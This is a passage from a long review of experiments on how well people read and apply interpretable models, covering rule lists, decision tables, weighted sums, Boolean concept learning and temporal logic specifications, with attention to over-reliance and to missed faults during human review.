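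In the first round, each extra chunk seemed to raise accuracy by two to four percentage points, although people took longer. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that some difficulties make people think more slowly and carefully. The later study did not reproduce the gain.

### Why "else" makes late rules hard to read

Everything so far concerns rules without an order. In a rule list, each rule also depends on all the rules above it.

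This matters little to someone who traces one applicant with known facts through the loan list, because by rule 3 the reader has already found that rules 1 and 2 do not apply and can forget them. It matters a lot to someone who starts from rule 3 and wants to know who gets a loan under it, because that reader has to reverse each earlier rule. Rule 1 is easy to reverse and means that debt must be 40 or less. Rule 2 is harder because it grants a loan to anyone who has both an income above 30 and a job, so an applicant gets past it by lacking the income, the job, or both.

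When the reader negates rule 2, its "and" becomes an "or". Each earlier rule with two conditions can fail in two ways, and the reader may have to consider every combination. If every rule in a list has two conditions, the tenth rule applies only when the nine before it fail, which gives 2^9 = 512 combinations. Some will be impossible or will overlap, but the reader still has to identify them.

Even a plain count of conditions grows quickly. A list of ten rules with two conditions each has 20 conditions on the page. To understand every rule in full, a reader has to consider 2 conditions for the first rule, 4 for the second and so on up to 20 for the tenth, which makes 110. For n rules with m conditions each, the total is

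m × n(n + 1) / 2

so doubling the length of a list roughly quadruples the work. With 20 rules, there are 40 conditions on the page and 420 to consider.

Order also makes lists risky to edit. If the lender deletes rule 1, an applicant with a debt of 50 and a guarantor will get a loan under rule 3, even though rule 3 has not changed.

A decision set avoids this dependence, and in the loan example it has only one more condition than the list (five instead of four).

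### Ordered rules compared with other formats

Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec introduced their decision sets in a paper that also compared them with rule lists. According to Lage and colleagues' summary, people were faster and more accurate with a decision set than with a rule list when describing where a model's output changes. That task requires reading the rules backward, which "else" makes difficult, so the result does not show that people trace single cases better with a set.

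Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, found a similar problem when they compared a rule list with a tree. Both were simpler models meant to explain a random forest (a large collection of decision trees that vote on the output) by imitating its predictions of patients' diabetes risk. The tree had 15 questions and 16 leaves, while the rule list was much smaller and laid out like a computer program. The participants were 46 graduate students who had a background in machine learning and knew how to program. They answered five questions about each model and could skip any that they couldn't work out in a minute or two.

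On average, the students were more accurate with the tree, even though it was larger. The gap was wide on a question about patients who take arthritis medication. With the rule list, the students had to see that only the first three lines mattered for these patients, because a rule list uses only the first rule that applies to a patient. About 30 of the 46 students (65 percent) answered correctly, compared with about 42 (91 percent) on the corresponding question about the tree.

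Readers can see from a tree's layout which branches don't apply to a patient, because once the patient's path turns left at a branching point, everything on the right is irrelevant. In a list, later lines look as relevant as earlier ones, so readers have to work out that some patients never reach them.

The students also answered questions about a program that balances a pole on a moving cart. This time Bastani and colleagues compared a tree with a decision set and found no significant difference in accuracy. One question was about the whole model: whether the program's action ever depends on the cart's position.

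These results are consistent with rule order being the main difficulty, but they do not isolate its effect. The researchers adapted the questions to each format, so the students did not answer exactly the same question about the list and the tree. The diabetes and cart models also differ in subject and size, as well as in whether their rules had an order. Lakkaraju and colleagues had developed a way of learning decision sets, and Bastani and colleagues a way of learning trees, and each team found that its own format did better. An independent comparison of the same model with and without "else" would be stronger evidence.

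Huysmans and colleagues compared more formats in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011): decision tables, trees with two branches at each point, and two kinds of rules. Propositional rules test one feature at a time, as in the loan example. Oblique rules test a weighted combination, such as whether twice the income minus the debt is above 20. Participants used these credit-scoring models to solve a set of problems.

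People were significantly more accurate, faster and more confident with decision tables than with any other format, and in a vote afterwards they also found them the easiest to use. A decision table gives each combination of conditions its own row. For the loan policy, it could look like this, where a dash means that the value makes no difference:

| Debt above 40 | Income above 30 | Employed | Guarantor | Output |
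| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | – | – | – | Refuse |
| No | Yes | Yes | – | Grant |
| No | Yes | No | Yes | Grant |
| No | Yes | No | No | Refuse |
| No | No | – | Yes | Grant |
| No | No | – | No | Refuse |

Each row corresponds to one leaf of the loan tree. A reader can read the rows in any order, since exactly one applies to each applicant. To find out what happens to applicants with a guarantor, the reader can read down one column, which is impossible with the rule list. This may partly explain why people did well with tables, although the experiment did not test it.

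Even with the better format, these inexperienced participants did worse as the models grew. Together with the first round of alien experiments, this suggests that the careful choice of participants was a major reason accuracy stayed flat in the main study by Lage and colleagues.

### When people prefer longer rules

However, some researchers have reported that people find larger models *more* understandable. Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) asked people to judge models from several programs that learn trees and rules, and the larger models sometimes did better. But the trees were all simple, and people may have rated some lower because those trees contradicted what they already believed.

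In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018), Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim tested whether people find a single rule more plausible when it is shorter. They used 158 pairs of computer-learned rules about traffic accidents, quality of life in cities, film ratings and poisonous mushrooms. Each pair usually contained a shorter and a longer rule that covered a similar number of cases. Across five experiments, 390 people made almost 3,000 judgments about which rule in a pair was more plausible and how strongly they preferred it. Participants showed no general preference for shorter rules, and they weakly preferred longer ones for two of the four topics.

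One possible explanation is the conjunction fallacy, the error of judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. Adding a condition to a rule can never make it fit more cases, but it can make the rule sound more convincing. If "has a guarantor" becomes "has a guarantor and a steady job", the rule applies to fewer applicants but may seem to give a better reason for a loan.

This is compatible with the finding that longer models are harder to use, because nobody in these experiments had to apply a rule to a case. Fürnkranz and colleagues call one model more *comprehensible* than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases, and more *plausible* if people are more likely to accept it. People can apply a rule perfectly and still find it unconvincing. In earlier work on the quality of life in cities, anyone with the facts could apply either of two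 rules, but people were more convinced by the one about having hosted the Summer Olympics than by the one about having at least 18 bands and more than one airline founded in 2000.

The researchers also chose topics on which participants could understand a rule but could not reliably tell whether it was true, so participants had to judge by what sounded right. Because the experiments varied the number of conditions in one rule, they don't show whether people would prefer a hundred rules to ten.

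People's opinions are more informative when they have just had to use the rules. In the alien experiments, participants rated difficulty right after each answer. Each extra rule raised the rating by about 0.05 on the five-point scale, or 0.4 between 2 rules and 10, and each extra chunk raised it by 0.18 to 0.25. Participants received a fixed fee, so slow questions also lowered their hourly pay, which may have affected the ratings. In contrast, people who only had to say which rule was more convincing sometimes preferred the longer one.

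A preference for detail can do harm when readers need to catch mistakes. Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan (2015), cited by Lage and colleagues, studied systems that advise on medical decisions. Overly detailed explanations made people trust the system more but rely on it too much. People given short explanations or none did not over-rely on it, but they trusted it less.

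## How many features can a person weigh at once?

People can work through a long list of features if they take them one at a time, although in experiments they often don't do this carefully. When the effect of each feature depends on the others and people have to consider them all together, they start to fail at about four features.

### Two features or eight

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked 3,800 people, over four experiments, to estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. The model was a weighted sum, which multiplies each feature by a fixed number and adds up the results. One version used two features:

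price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

One version of the model priced an apartment with one bathroom and 750 square feet at $840,000. The other version kept these numbers and added six features, such as the number of bedrooms, the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people saw either a two-feature or an eight-feature model, with its formula shown or hidden, or had no model at all. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment. For the ordinary apartments in the test, both models gave the same price when rounded to the nearest $100,000, so the groups with a model differed only in what the researchers told them about it.

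The participants practised on ten apartments, seeing both the model's price and the actual price for each. They then guessed what the model would predict for new apartments. This table gives the average gap between their guesses and the model's price, as reported in the 2021 version of the paper.

| Model | Formula shown | Formula hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two features | $132,000 | $206,000 |
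| Eight features | $261,000 | $239,000 |

The apartments sold for about $1.2 million on average, so the errors ranged from 11 to 22 percent of a typical price. Seeing the formula helped people a lot when it had two features. When it had eight, the people who could see it did worst of the four groups, even though they had all the information they needed to calculate the answer. The second experiment, with 750 new people and prices a tenth as high, produced the same ranking.

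The two-feature formula takes four steps of arithmetic and the eight-feature one takes sixteen. Anyone who calculated either one correctly would be within $50,000 of the model's price, the most that rounding can change it. Even with two features, then, many people must have estimated instead of calculating, or made mistakes. The experiment shows what people do when they earn $2.50 for pricing 22 apartments, and a patient person with a calculator could have worked out either formula. The eight-feature formula may also have puzzled people because it subtracted money for extra rooms, to offset what it had already added for bedrooms and bathrooms.

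Being able to predict the model did not help people use it. Participants with the two-feature formula followed the model's prices no more closely than those with the eight-feature black box. On ordinary apartments, both groups would have done better on average by copying the model's price.

### Why people missed an obvious mistake

The last two apartments in the test were trick questions. The formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are, so it priced a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms at about $1.5 million. The researchers made this apartment up, so it has no true price, but they are confident that the formula's price is too high.

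The researchers expected people who could see the formula to correct the price more than the others did, because the formula shows where the extra money comes from. Instead, they stayed closer to the model's price. The four groups' average estimates ranged from $1.25 million to $1.48 million. The other trap was a real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms. People without a model priced it most accurately, and people who saw a formula priced it less accurately than those with a black-box model.

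Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people facing a screen full of numbers overlook how odd the apartment is. They call this information overload, meaning a limit on visual attention, not memory. They also suspect that people stayed close to a number they had just written down. Each participant estimated the apartment's price while looking at their guess of the model's price. Those with the two-feature formula could work out that the model would count all three bathrooms, so they had guessed high. Those with a black box tended to guess the model's price too low, apparently because they assumed that the model would adjust for the strange layout.

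Two more experiments tested these ideas. In the third, 1,000 people priced all the apartments before they saw any model, and seeing the formula then made no detectable difference to how well they corrected the model's mistakes. In the fourth, 800 people used the two-feature model without first guessing what price it would give. Half saw a red warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the formula stayed closer to the inflated price, as before, so writing down a guess cannot be the whole explanation. With the warning, people corrected the price more, and the formula no longer made a significant difference.

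This fits the idea of overload but does not prove it. In the warning, people were also asked to take the unusual layout into account, which could have moved them away from the model's price regardless of why they had stayed close to it. The experiments did not record where people looked. People may instead find a price more convincing when they can see its calculation. In the first experiment, they reported slightly more confidence in the two-feature formula than in the eight-feature black box, but the second experiment did not reproduce this.

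The researchers designed the trap apartments by reading the formula and noticing how much it added for a bathroom. So the display that may have distracted people from one odd apartment also made it easy to work out which apartments the model would get wrong. An organisation could have one person study the formula for weaknesses and another judge each case before seeing the model's output, much as participants did in the third experiment.

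### Are simple models easier to anticipate than black boxes?

*It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) compared readable models with black boxes in two areas of public policy. The study surveyed 168 people working in schools about models that predict whether a student will fail, and 168 people working in property about models that predict whether a house will sell for at least $645,000. Each person saw one readable model (a decision tree or a weighted sum) and one black box (a random forest). Some saw the forest with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature raised or lowered a particular prediction.

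For each model, participants looked at one student or house and predicted the output. The researchers found no significant difference between readable models and black boxes. Average scores were highest for the forest without SHAP in the school survey and for the forest with SHAP in the housing survey.

Bell and colleagues conclude that black boxes may often be the easier models to understand, but their comparisons of individual models don't support this. No model did significantly better than the decision tree in either survey. With houses, people predicted the tree significantly better than they predicted the weighted sum or the forest without SHAP. Averaging the tree with the weighted sum hides the tree's advantage. Each person also answered only one such question per model, so the surveys could easily have missed moderate differences.

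Every participant, including those given a black-box model, saw a table of how important each feature was to the model. In the school survey, almost nine in ten participants named the student's first-year grade as the most important feature. A teacher who knows this can expect the model to flag a student with very poor first-year grades, without knowing how it combines the features. People who know the subject can predict an accurate model's output by predicting the real outcome. This helps them on typical cases but misleads them where the model is wrong, as with the three-bathroom apartment.

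The tree worked badly for another task, naming the feature that mattered most in the model overall. With the housing tree, 76 people split 30, 24, 20 and 2 among four features. With the weighted sum, 71 of 84 people chose the same feature. Many people picked the feature at the top of the tree or one at the bottom, although the table showed that another mattered more. The question caused some of the trouble because it showed a single house but asked about the whole model.

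Participants rated the readable models as more confusing than the black boxes, and Bell and colleagues also blame information overload. In the school survey, people who said they were confused made worse predictions, except with the forest without SHAP, where only 14 people said so. But people tend to feel confused by tasks they find hard, so this does not show that the extra information caused their errors.

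### What memory limits apply to

George Miller's 1956 paper *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* gave the best-known estimate of how many items people can keep in mind. Nelson Cowan argued in 2001 that the number is closer to four. In *The Magical Mystery Four*, he explains that the number of items people can repeat back varies with the task, but a central store holds a more constant three to five meaningful items in young adults. An item can be a chunk of related information, such as "steady earner" for the loan officer.

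Neither figure limits how many features a model can have if people can look at it while they work, just as with tracing a tree on the page. To work out the eight-feature price, a person needs to remember only the running total and the current term. With 80 features, the sum would take ten times as long, but the person wouldn't have to remember more at once. Memory limits matter more when people have to use the model without looking at it or can't break the task into steps.

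### Features that depend on each other

In the apartment formula, an extra bathroom adds $350,000 regardless of the other features. Features interact when the effect of one depends on another. For real buyers, bathrooms and bedrooms presumably interact, because a third bathroom is worth less in a one-bedroom apartment than in a four-bedroom one.

The features in the loan policy from the first section also interact, because the effect of a guarantor depends on all three of the others. If the applicant's debt is above 40, a guarantor makes no difference. Below that, a guarantor makes a difference unless the applicant has both a job and an income above 30.

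*Processing capacity defined by relational complexity* (Halford, Wilson and Phillips, 1998) proposed measuring people's capacity by the number of variables they can relate to each other, whereas Miller had counted separate items. *How many variables can humans process?* (Halford, Baker and colleagues, 2005) then tested how many variables people can relate.

Thirty academics were shown bar graphs of interactions between two to five made-up variables and had to complete a description of each graph so that it matched the bars. They were used to reading data of this kind, but the variables were unfamiliar, which made it hard to group them into chunks. They had to consider all the variables in a problem together to get the right answer.

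Halford and colleagues found that participants were significantly slower and less accurate with four variables than with three, and did no better than chance with five. One participant said of the harder problems, "I kept losing information," according to the news article *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005). The researchers conclude that a structure of four variables is at the limit of what people can process.

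A clerk can still use a rule with five interacting features despite this limit. The loan policy already has four, and a clerk can work through them line by line. The experiment was designed to prevent this, so its result applies to someone who wants to understand how all the features work together. A manager who asks when a guarantor matters needs that understanding, at least until someone writes out the cases.

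The limit also doesn't explain why people overlooked the three-bathroom apartment. To see that something was wrong, they only had to compare the number of bathrooms with the number of bedrooms. Anyone can do that, which fits the suggestion that people could have noticed the problem but were looking at something else.

Halford warned in the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005) that people who have too many variables to consider may switch to a simpler version of the task that leaves some out. The experiment did not test this, but the loan policy can illustrate it. Suppose an official forgets about employment and treats an income above 30 as enough. The official will wrongly grant loans only to people with a debt of 40 or less, an income above 30, no job and no guarantor. Most applicants will still get the right answer, so the error could go unnoticed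 for a long time.

The figure of four comes from a small group of academics doing one kind of task. People with less practice at reading graphs might manage fewer, and people who know the subject might manage more.

### Why some rules are harder to learn

Two rules can use the same features and still differ greatly in difficulty. Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins (1961) showed this by asking people to learn to sort eight items into two groups of four. The items had three features with two values each. Middlesex University's *Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins* gives the example of items that are black or white, big or small, and triangles or squares.

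There are 70 ways to choose four items out of eight, but they form just six kinds of rule if rules that differ only by swapping features count as the same. People found rules about one feature, such as "black", easiest to learn. Rules that combine two features, such as "black squares and white triangles", were the next easiest. Three other kinds were harder than these and about equally difficult. The hardest kind depends on all three features in every case, such as a rule that an item belongs if it has an odd number of the properties black, big and triangular.

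Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, proposed that a rule is as hard to learn as its shortest formula is long. The formula may use only AND, OR and NOT, and its length is the number of times it mentions a feature. ("Not black", or white, counts as one mention, the same as black.)

To apply this to "black squares and white triangles", start by listing the four items that belong:

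- black AND square AND big
- black AND square AND small
- white AND triangle AND big
- white AND triangle AND small

The list mentions features 12 times. The two black squares differ only in size, so size makes no difference and "black AND square" covers both. The white triangles shorten in the same way:

(black AND square) OR (white AND triangle)

This formula has four mentions, so the rule has a complexity of 4. Now take the odd-number rule:

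- black AND small AND square
- white AND big AND square
- white AND small AND triangle
- black AND big AND triangle

Again there are 12 mentions, but any two of these items differ in two features, so no feature drops out. The only saving comes from mentioning each colour once instead of twice:

(black AND ((small AND square) OR (big AND triangle))) OR (white AND ((big AND square) OR (small AND triangle)))

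The complexity is 10. The loan formula contains four features, each appearing once, so its complexity is 4. By this measure, a rule with three features can be much more complex than one with four.

The difference grows with the number of features. A decision tree for the odd-number rule must test every feature on every path, so it needs 8 leaves for three features and 1,024 for ten. A tree that checks whether an item has all ten features needs only 11 leaves, because it can stop at the first missing feature.

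Feldman tested 41 kinds of rule, with three or four features, on 215 people. They saw drawings of amoebas whose nuclei differed in features such as shape and size. For 10 to 20 seconds, the screen showed which amoebas belonged to a species and which did not. People then sorted them from memory. They made more mistakes when the shortest logical formula for the rule was longer, and fewer when the species was the smaller of the two groups. These two factors together explained about half of the variation in accuracy.

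Complexity leaves half of the variation in difficulty unexplained, so Feldman's description of the result as a law, with difficulty directly proportional to complexity, is too strong. Chater (2000), in *The logic of human learning*, called the result important but noted that it covers a restricted kind of concept.

Feldman's figures for complexity are not all correct, either. Finding the shortest formula is hard even for a computer, so Feldman used approximate methods, which sometimes miss a shorter version. One of the three middling kinds of rule in the 1961 study can be written as "white squares and small triangles", or

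(white AND square) OR (small AND triangle)

This rule contains four mentions of features, but Feldman counts six for rules of this kind. The correct count makes it exactly as complex as "black squares and white triangles", which people found easier to learn. Complexity therefore matches difficulty less closely than Feldman reported.

### Learning a rule and using a written one

The people in these experiments had to work out the rule from examples and remember it, while a clerk with the loan policy only has to apply what is on the page. A rule that is hard to learn can be easy to apply. Someone who reads "accept items with an odd number of these properties: black, big, triangle" only has to count how many of the three an item has. The rule is long by Feldman's measure because "an odd number" cannot be written briefly with AND, OR and NOT.

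Feldman's results are therefore a poor guide to how many mistakes people make with a written rule in front of them. They are more relevant to people who work from memory, as participants in the mushroom and wine experiment did when they had to recall a tree. Staff who apply the same policy every day may also stop looking at it and rely on the version they have learned.

The results also apply to anyone who has to infer a model's rule from its decisions. In the apartment experiment, the people with a black box did this when they guessed the model's prices after ten examples. The model was a weighted sum, in which every bathroom adds the same amount, so each example helped them predict all the others. An auditor who has only a lender's past decisions faces a harder task if the features interact, because a guarantor may affect the decision differently from one applicant to the next.

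## Can people tell what a logical formula allows?

People rarely make mistakes when they check one situation against a formula written in plain English, but they do much worse when they have to decide whether everything a formula allows is acceptable. In one experiment on that task, participants would have scored higher on average by approving every formula.

### Formulas about facts and formulas about time

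The loan formula in the first section belongs to propositional logic. Logicians write AND as ∧, OR as ∨ and NOT as ¬. With d for a debt above 40, i for an income above 30, e for having a job and g for having a guarantor, the formula becomes:

¬d ∧ ((i ∧ e) ∨ g)

Temporal logic adds operators for time, so a formula can describe how a system should behave from one step to the next. The most common kind, linear temporal logic, has four main operators.

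| Symbols | In words |
| --- | --- |
| G x | x is true now and at every later step |
| F x | x is true at least once, now or later |
| X x | x is true at the next step |
| x U y | y is true at some point, and x is true at every step before that |

Signal temporal logic adds measurements and time limits. An engineer who wants a robot to reach a flag without coming close to a guard might write:

F[0,30] (at flag) ∧ G[0,10] (distance to guard > 1)

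In words, the robot reaches the flag within 30 steps, and for the first 10 steps it stays more than one square away from the guard.

This formula separates the routes the robot may take from those it may not, but it does not pick one. Someone can ask whether a particular route satisfies the formula, which is much like forward simulation. For example, a robot that keeps three squares away from the guard and reaches the flag at step 8 satisfies it. Someone can also ask the whole-model question of whether the robot stays clear of the guard on *every* route the formula allows. The answer is no, because a robot that brushes past the guard at step 15 and reaches the flag at step 20 also satisfies the formula.

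### Checking one situation

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of the Knowledge Compilation Map*, Booth, Muise and Shah (2019) tested whether people could apply a propositional formula to a single situation. Each formula described when a computer-controlled agent would take a certain action in highway driving, emergency triage or a hand game called chopsticks. One gave the conditions under which a car merges left. The 25 participants saw a situation and a formula, written in English as an indented list, and decided whether the agent would take the action. The researchers made some agents behave badly so that participants could not rely on common sense.

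Participants answered 60 questions each and got 92.6 percent right, taking about half a minute per question. The size of the formula affected how long they took and how confident they felt, but there was no sign that it affected accuracy. The alien experiments produced a similar pattern with rule sets. The researchers had also planned to test two ways of writing formulas that made them far longer, but dropped both because people in the pilot studies were unwilling to work through them. The accuracy result therefore applies only to formulas that people were willing to read.

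A formula's topic mattered more than its size. The topic affected accuracy, time and confidence. Of the 25 participants, 17 called the hand game the hardest, partly because they had to do sums and keep track of which left hand belonged to whom.

Booth and colleagues also rewrote the same formulas in several equivalent forms. A list of alternatives, each a plain combination of conditions, like the decision set for the loan policy, gave no significant advantage on any measure, although many researchers assume that people do best with this form. Negating whole groups of conditions, with phrases such as "none of" or "not all of", did affect accuracy. That result was only just significant, and negation was one of eight properties tested, but the interviews support it, since 23 of the 25 participants named "none of" as particularly hard. Negation also caused mistakes in the survey on animal trees.

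### Checking everything a formula allows

In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether people can tell what a whole formula allows. Their 62 participants included members of the public and researchers in formal methods, the field that uses logic to specify and check computer systems. In a game of capture the flag on a grid, a blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home without running into red players. Each participant judged 30 specifications, formulas that the blue team's routes had to satisfy. The specifications had 17 to 49 symbols and two to four levels of nesting.

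For each specification, participants chose one of three answers: every route it allows wins the game, no route can satisfy it, or it allows the blue team to lose. On average, they chose correctly 45 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. Half of the specifications guaranteed a win, so always choosing that answer would have scored about 50 percent.

People were more likely to approve a faulty specification than to reject a sound one. They were right more often than wrong when a specification guaranteed a win, but the reverse was true when it allowed a loss. This is bad for oversight because approving a faulty specification lets the fault through, while rejecting a sound one mostly causes delay.

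Siu and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that people generally take longer to process negative information and tend to favour leaving things as they are. The other is that they may look for one winning route and stop when they find it. Someone reading the formula about the guard might picture a robot that walks to the flag and keeps its distance from the guard, see that it satisfies the formula, and approve the formula. A single losing route would prove the formula faulty, but finding a winning route proves little, because most faulty specifications in such a game allow some winning routes too.

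Participants were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The difference was statistically detectable but was less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The 13 people who were familiar with formal methods tended to score somewhat higher, but they were very confident whether they were right or wrong. In the experiment by Booth and colleagues, however, confidence was a good guide to accuracy. A manager could therefore ask reviewers how sure they are when they check single situations, but would learn little from asking about a whole specification.

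Some participants saw the specifications as raw formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. Participants preferred the text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. The number of symbols and the depth of nesting also made no significant difference, although there was a slight trend towards more mistakes on larger specifications.

Researchers often justify using temporal logic by saying that people can interpret it. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim, but none had tested it on anyone other than the paper's own authors.

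### Making people draw examples

If people approve too easily because they imagine only one route, drawing more routes might help. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested this in *STL: Still Tricky Logic* with 55 people and a similar game. Each participant judged ten specifications, which were longer, with 43 to 97 symbols and three to five levels of nesting. This time participants could give only two answers, that the robot always wins or that it can lose.

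Before answering, two of the three groups had to draw routes that satisfied the specification. They had to draw three winning routes to approve it or one losing route to reject it. In one of these groups, software rejected any route that broke the specification.

| Group | Correct | Mean time for the experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No drawing | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
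| Drawing with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The average score was 65 percent. Every group scored above the 50 percent expected from guessing, and the differences between groups were not significant. These figures exclude eight people who gave up. With about 15 people left in each group and scores this varied, the experiment could easily have missed even a ten-point gain. It therefore rules out a very large benefit from practice within a single session, but a smaller, still useful benefit remains possible.

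The score of 65 percent is not directly comparable with the earlier 45 percent, because people chose between two answers instead of three, which made guessing easier. If people either knew the answer or guessed evenly among the options, they knew about 30 percent of the answers in the experiment with two options and 18 percent in the one with three. The gap then shrinks from 20 points to 12. This correction is rough, since people in the earlier experiment did not guess evenly, and the two groups also had different instructions. The higher score on longer specifications therefore doesn't mean that length helps.

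When a specification allowed a loss, people who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn routes that satisfied it than people who rightly rejected it. Those who approved it often understood the formula well enough to draw correct examples but reached the wrong conclusion from them. Some people who rejected it reached the right answer for a bad reason, because they had drawn a losing route that the specification ruled out.

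Hurley and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between sound and faulty specifications, so they did not reproduce the bias towards approval. Their design may have hidden it. In two of the three groups, approving a specification required three drawings and rejecting it required only one, which gave people a reason to reject. They also had far fewer answers in which to detect a bias.

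One participant searched for ways the robot could lose, as the question requires, by imagining a "suicidal" robot that was trying to get caught. If the specification left no way to be caught, the participant checked whether the robot could still run out of time. Hurley and colleagues suggest testing whether people who look for loopholes professionally, such as lawyers and compliance officers, do better than experts in logic.

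### Common misreadings of temporal logic

People also misunderstand the operators themselves, even people who work with them. Two researchers attended a talk on robot planning in which the speaker made a mistake while introducing temporal logic, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. That mistake led to the surveys that Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) report in *Little Tricky Logic*. Over two years, they gave short formulas to three classes of students and to 29 researchers who had used temporal logic before. Most of the formulas described a panel with red, green and blue lights.

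The table shows three of the misreadings they found and a fourth from a later study. The arrow means "if … then".

| Formula | What people think it means | What it means |
| --- | --- | --- |
| red U blue | Red may stay on forever and blue may never come on | Blue has to come on at some point |
| red U blue | Red has to go off when blue comes on | Red may go off or stay on |
| red → X X X red | Whenever red is on, it is on again three steps later | If red is on at the start, it is on three steps later |
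| F (red ∧ X G ¬red) | Red is on exactly once | Red is on at some point and never after that, but it may also have been on before |

About half of the 57 students in one class made the first mistake, as did 9 of the 11 students the researchers interviewed. Everyday English encourages the second mistake. In the talk *Eventually, Understanding*, Prasad, Greenman and colleagues give the example of a robot whose motor is on until it reaches its destination. Most listeners would assume that the motor then stops, but the formula "on U destination" also allows it to keep running.

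The follow-up by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, collected over 3,000 answers. This table shows the share of wrong answers on three tasks for beginners who had only read a textbook, students in a course that taught temporal logic, and researchers at a symposium on the subject.

| Task | Beginners | Students | Researchers |
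| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decide whether one sequence of events satisfies a formula | 27% | 3% | 8% |
| Describe a formula in English | 48% | 16% | 20% |
| Write a formula for an English statement | 66% | 25% | 34% |

The columns are hard to compare, because the groups answered different questions and the researchers were short of time. But every group did best on single sequences and worst on writing formulas.

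The approval problem also appeared when people judged single sequences. When Siu and colleagues reanalysed the 2022 surveys, they found signs that people had more trouble spotting a sequence that broke a formula than confirming one that satisfied it. In one group, answers about sequences that broke the formula were not significantly more often right than wrong.

Many of the faulty formulas allowed too much. For example, fourteen people, some of them researchers, wrote the last formula in the table of misreadings when they tried to say that red is on exactly once. *Right or Wrong* (2024), a study of how beginners write formal models, found that about 7 percent of submissions in simpler logics were wrong only in being too permissive, compared with about 15 percent when beginners used temporal operators or statements about "all" or "some" objects. These mistakes are hard for the writer to notice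 because the formula accepts every behaviour the writer had in mind, along with others the writer never considered.

People still need to check a formula that a language model writes. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) classifies the errors in such translations. In 32 cases the formula left out part of the requirement, and in 23 it could be true even when the system violated the requirement.

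### Teaching people to read formulas

Because the same misreadings recur, teachers can target them. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes a free online tutor in which each wrong answer matches a known misreading. If the correct formula is "G (engine on → F headlight on)", one wrong option leaves out the G, so a learner who picks it probably assumes that a formula applies at every step by default. The tutor then shows a sequence of events that satisfies one of the two formulas but not the other. After at least five wrong answers, it also explains the misreading that best fits the learner's mistakes.

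By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions and gotten 23 percent of them wrong. The missing "always" accounted for 29 percent of the wrong answers, more than any other misreading. These totals show what learners find difficult but not whether they improved.

People can also choose a formula without reading it. *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method in which a language model proposes several formulas, and a program finds sequences of events that some of them allow and others forbid. The person accepts or rejects each sequence, and the program discards formulas that disagree with those judgments. According to *Eventually, Understanding*, people with essentially no knowledge of temporal logic needed a median of 8 judgments to choose among three formulas and 13 to choose among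 nine. However, if every proposed formula has the same gap, no sequence will separate them on that point, and the person may never see the gap.

People without training in logic can also do well with formulas if the task is modest. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) reports that such participants were good at reading and writing short temporal queries, which they used to search for particular behaviour by a simulated driver, but that some ignored the constraints in a query. This matters less in a search than in a safety check, since the user can look at the results and try again.

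### Is the problem size, notation or the number of behaviours?

Unfamiliar symbols explain little of the difficulty. English text did not significantly improve accuracy in the capture-the-flag experiment, and Greenman and colleagues found the same misreadings whether the operators appeared as letters or as words. Words also caused a new mistake when one tool used "after" for the operator X. Some students used it to join two events, as in ordinary English, and the tool accepted the result as a formula with a different meaning. Siu and colleagues cite a study by Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer in which students learning the specification language Z recognised symbols correctly 89 percent of the time but interpreted incomplete operations correctly only 63 percent of the time.

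Misunderstood operators are a more serious problem, because people can still misunderstand them after translation into English. But they don't explain every mistake. Hurley and colleagues used only the operators F and G, so confusion about "until" cannot have caused any of the mistakes in their experiment.

Having to consider every permitted behaviour is probably the main source of difficulty. People got over 90 percent right when they checked single situations, and did far worse when they had to judge everything a specification allowed. That comparison is weak on its own, since the experiments also differed in their formulas, participants and answer options. The drawings are better evidence, because people drew correct examples and still approved a faulty specification. But a third of the routes drawn without feedback broke the specification, so many participants also had trouble with single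 routes. A better test would give similar people the same formulas and ask some about one route and others about every route the formula allows.

Size had no significant effect in either experiment, but this is weak evidence about larger formulas. The longest specification in the capture-the-flag experiment had less than three times as many symbols as the shortest, and in the experiment with drawings the ratio was just over two. Participants in the capture-the-flag experiment also scored lower than they would have by always approving, which left little room for longer specifications to reduce their scores. Both analyses looked at accuracy, whereas in other experiments greater size mostly slowed people down.

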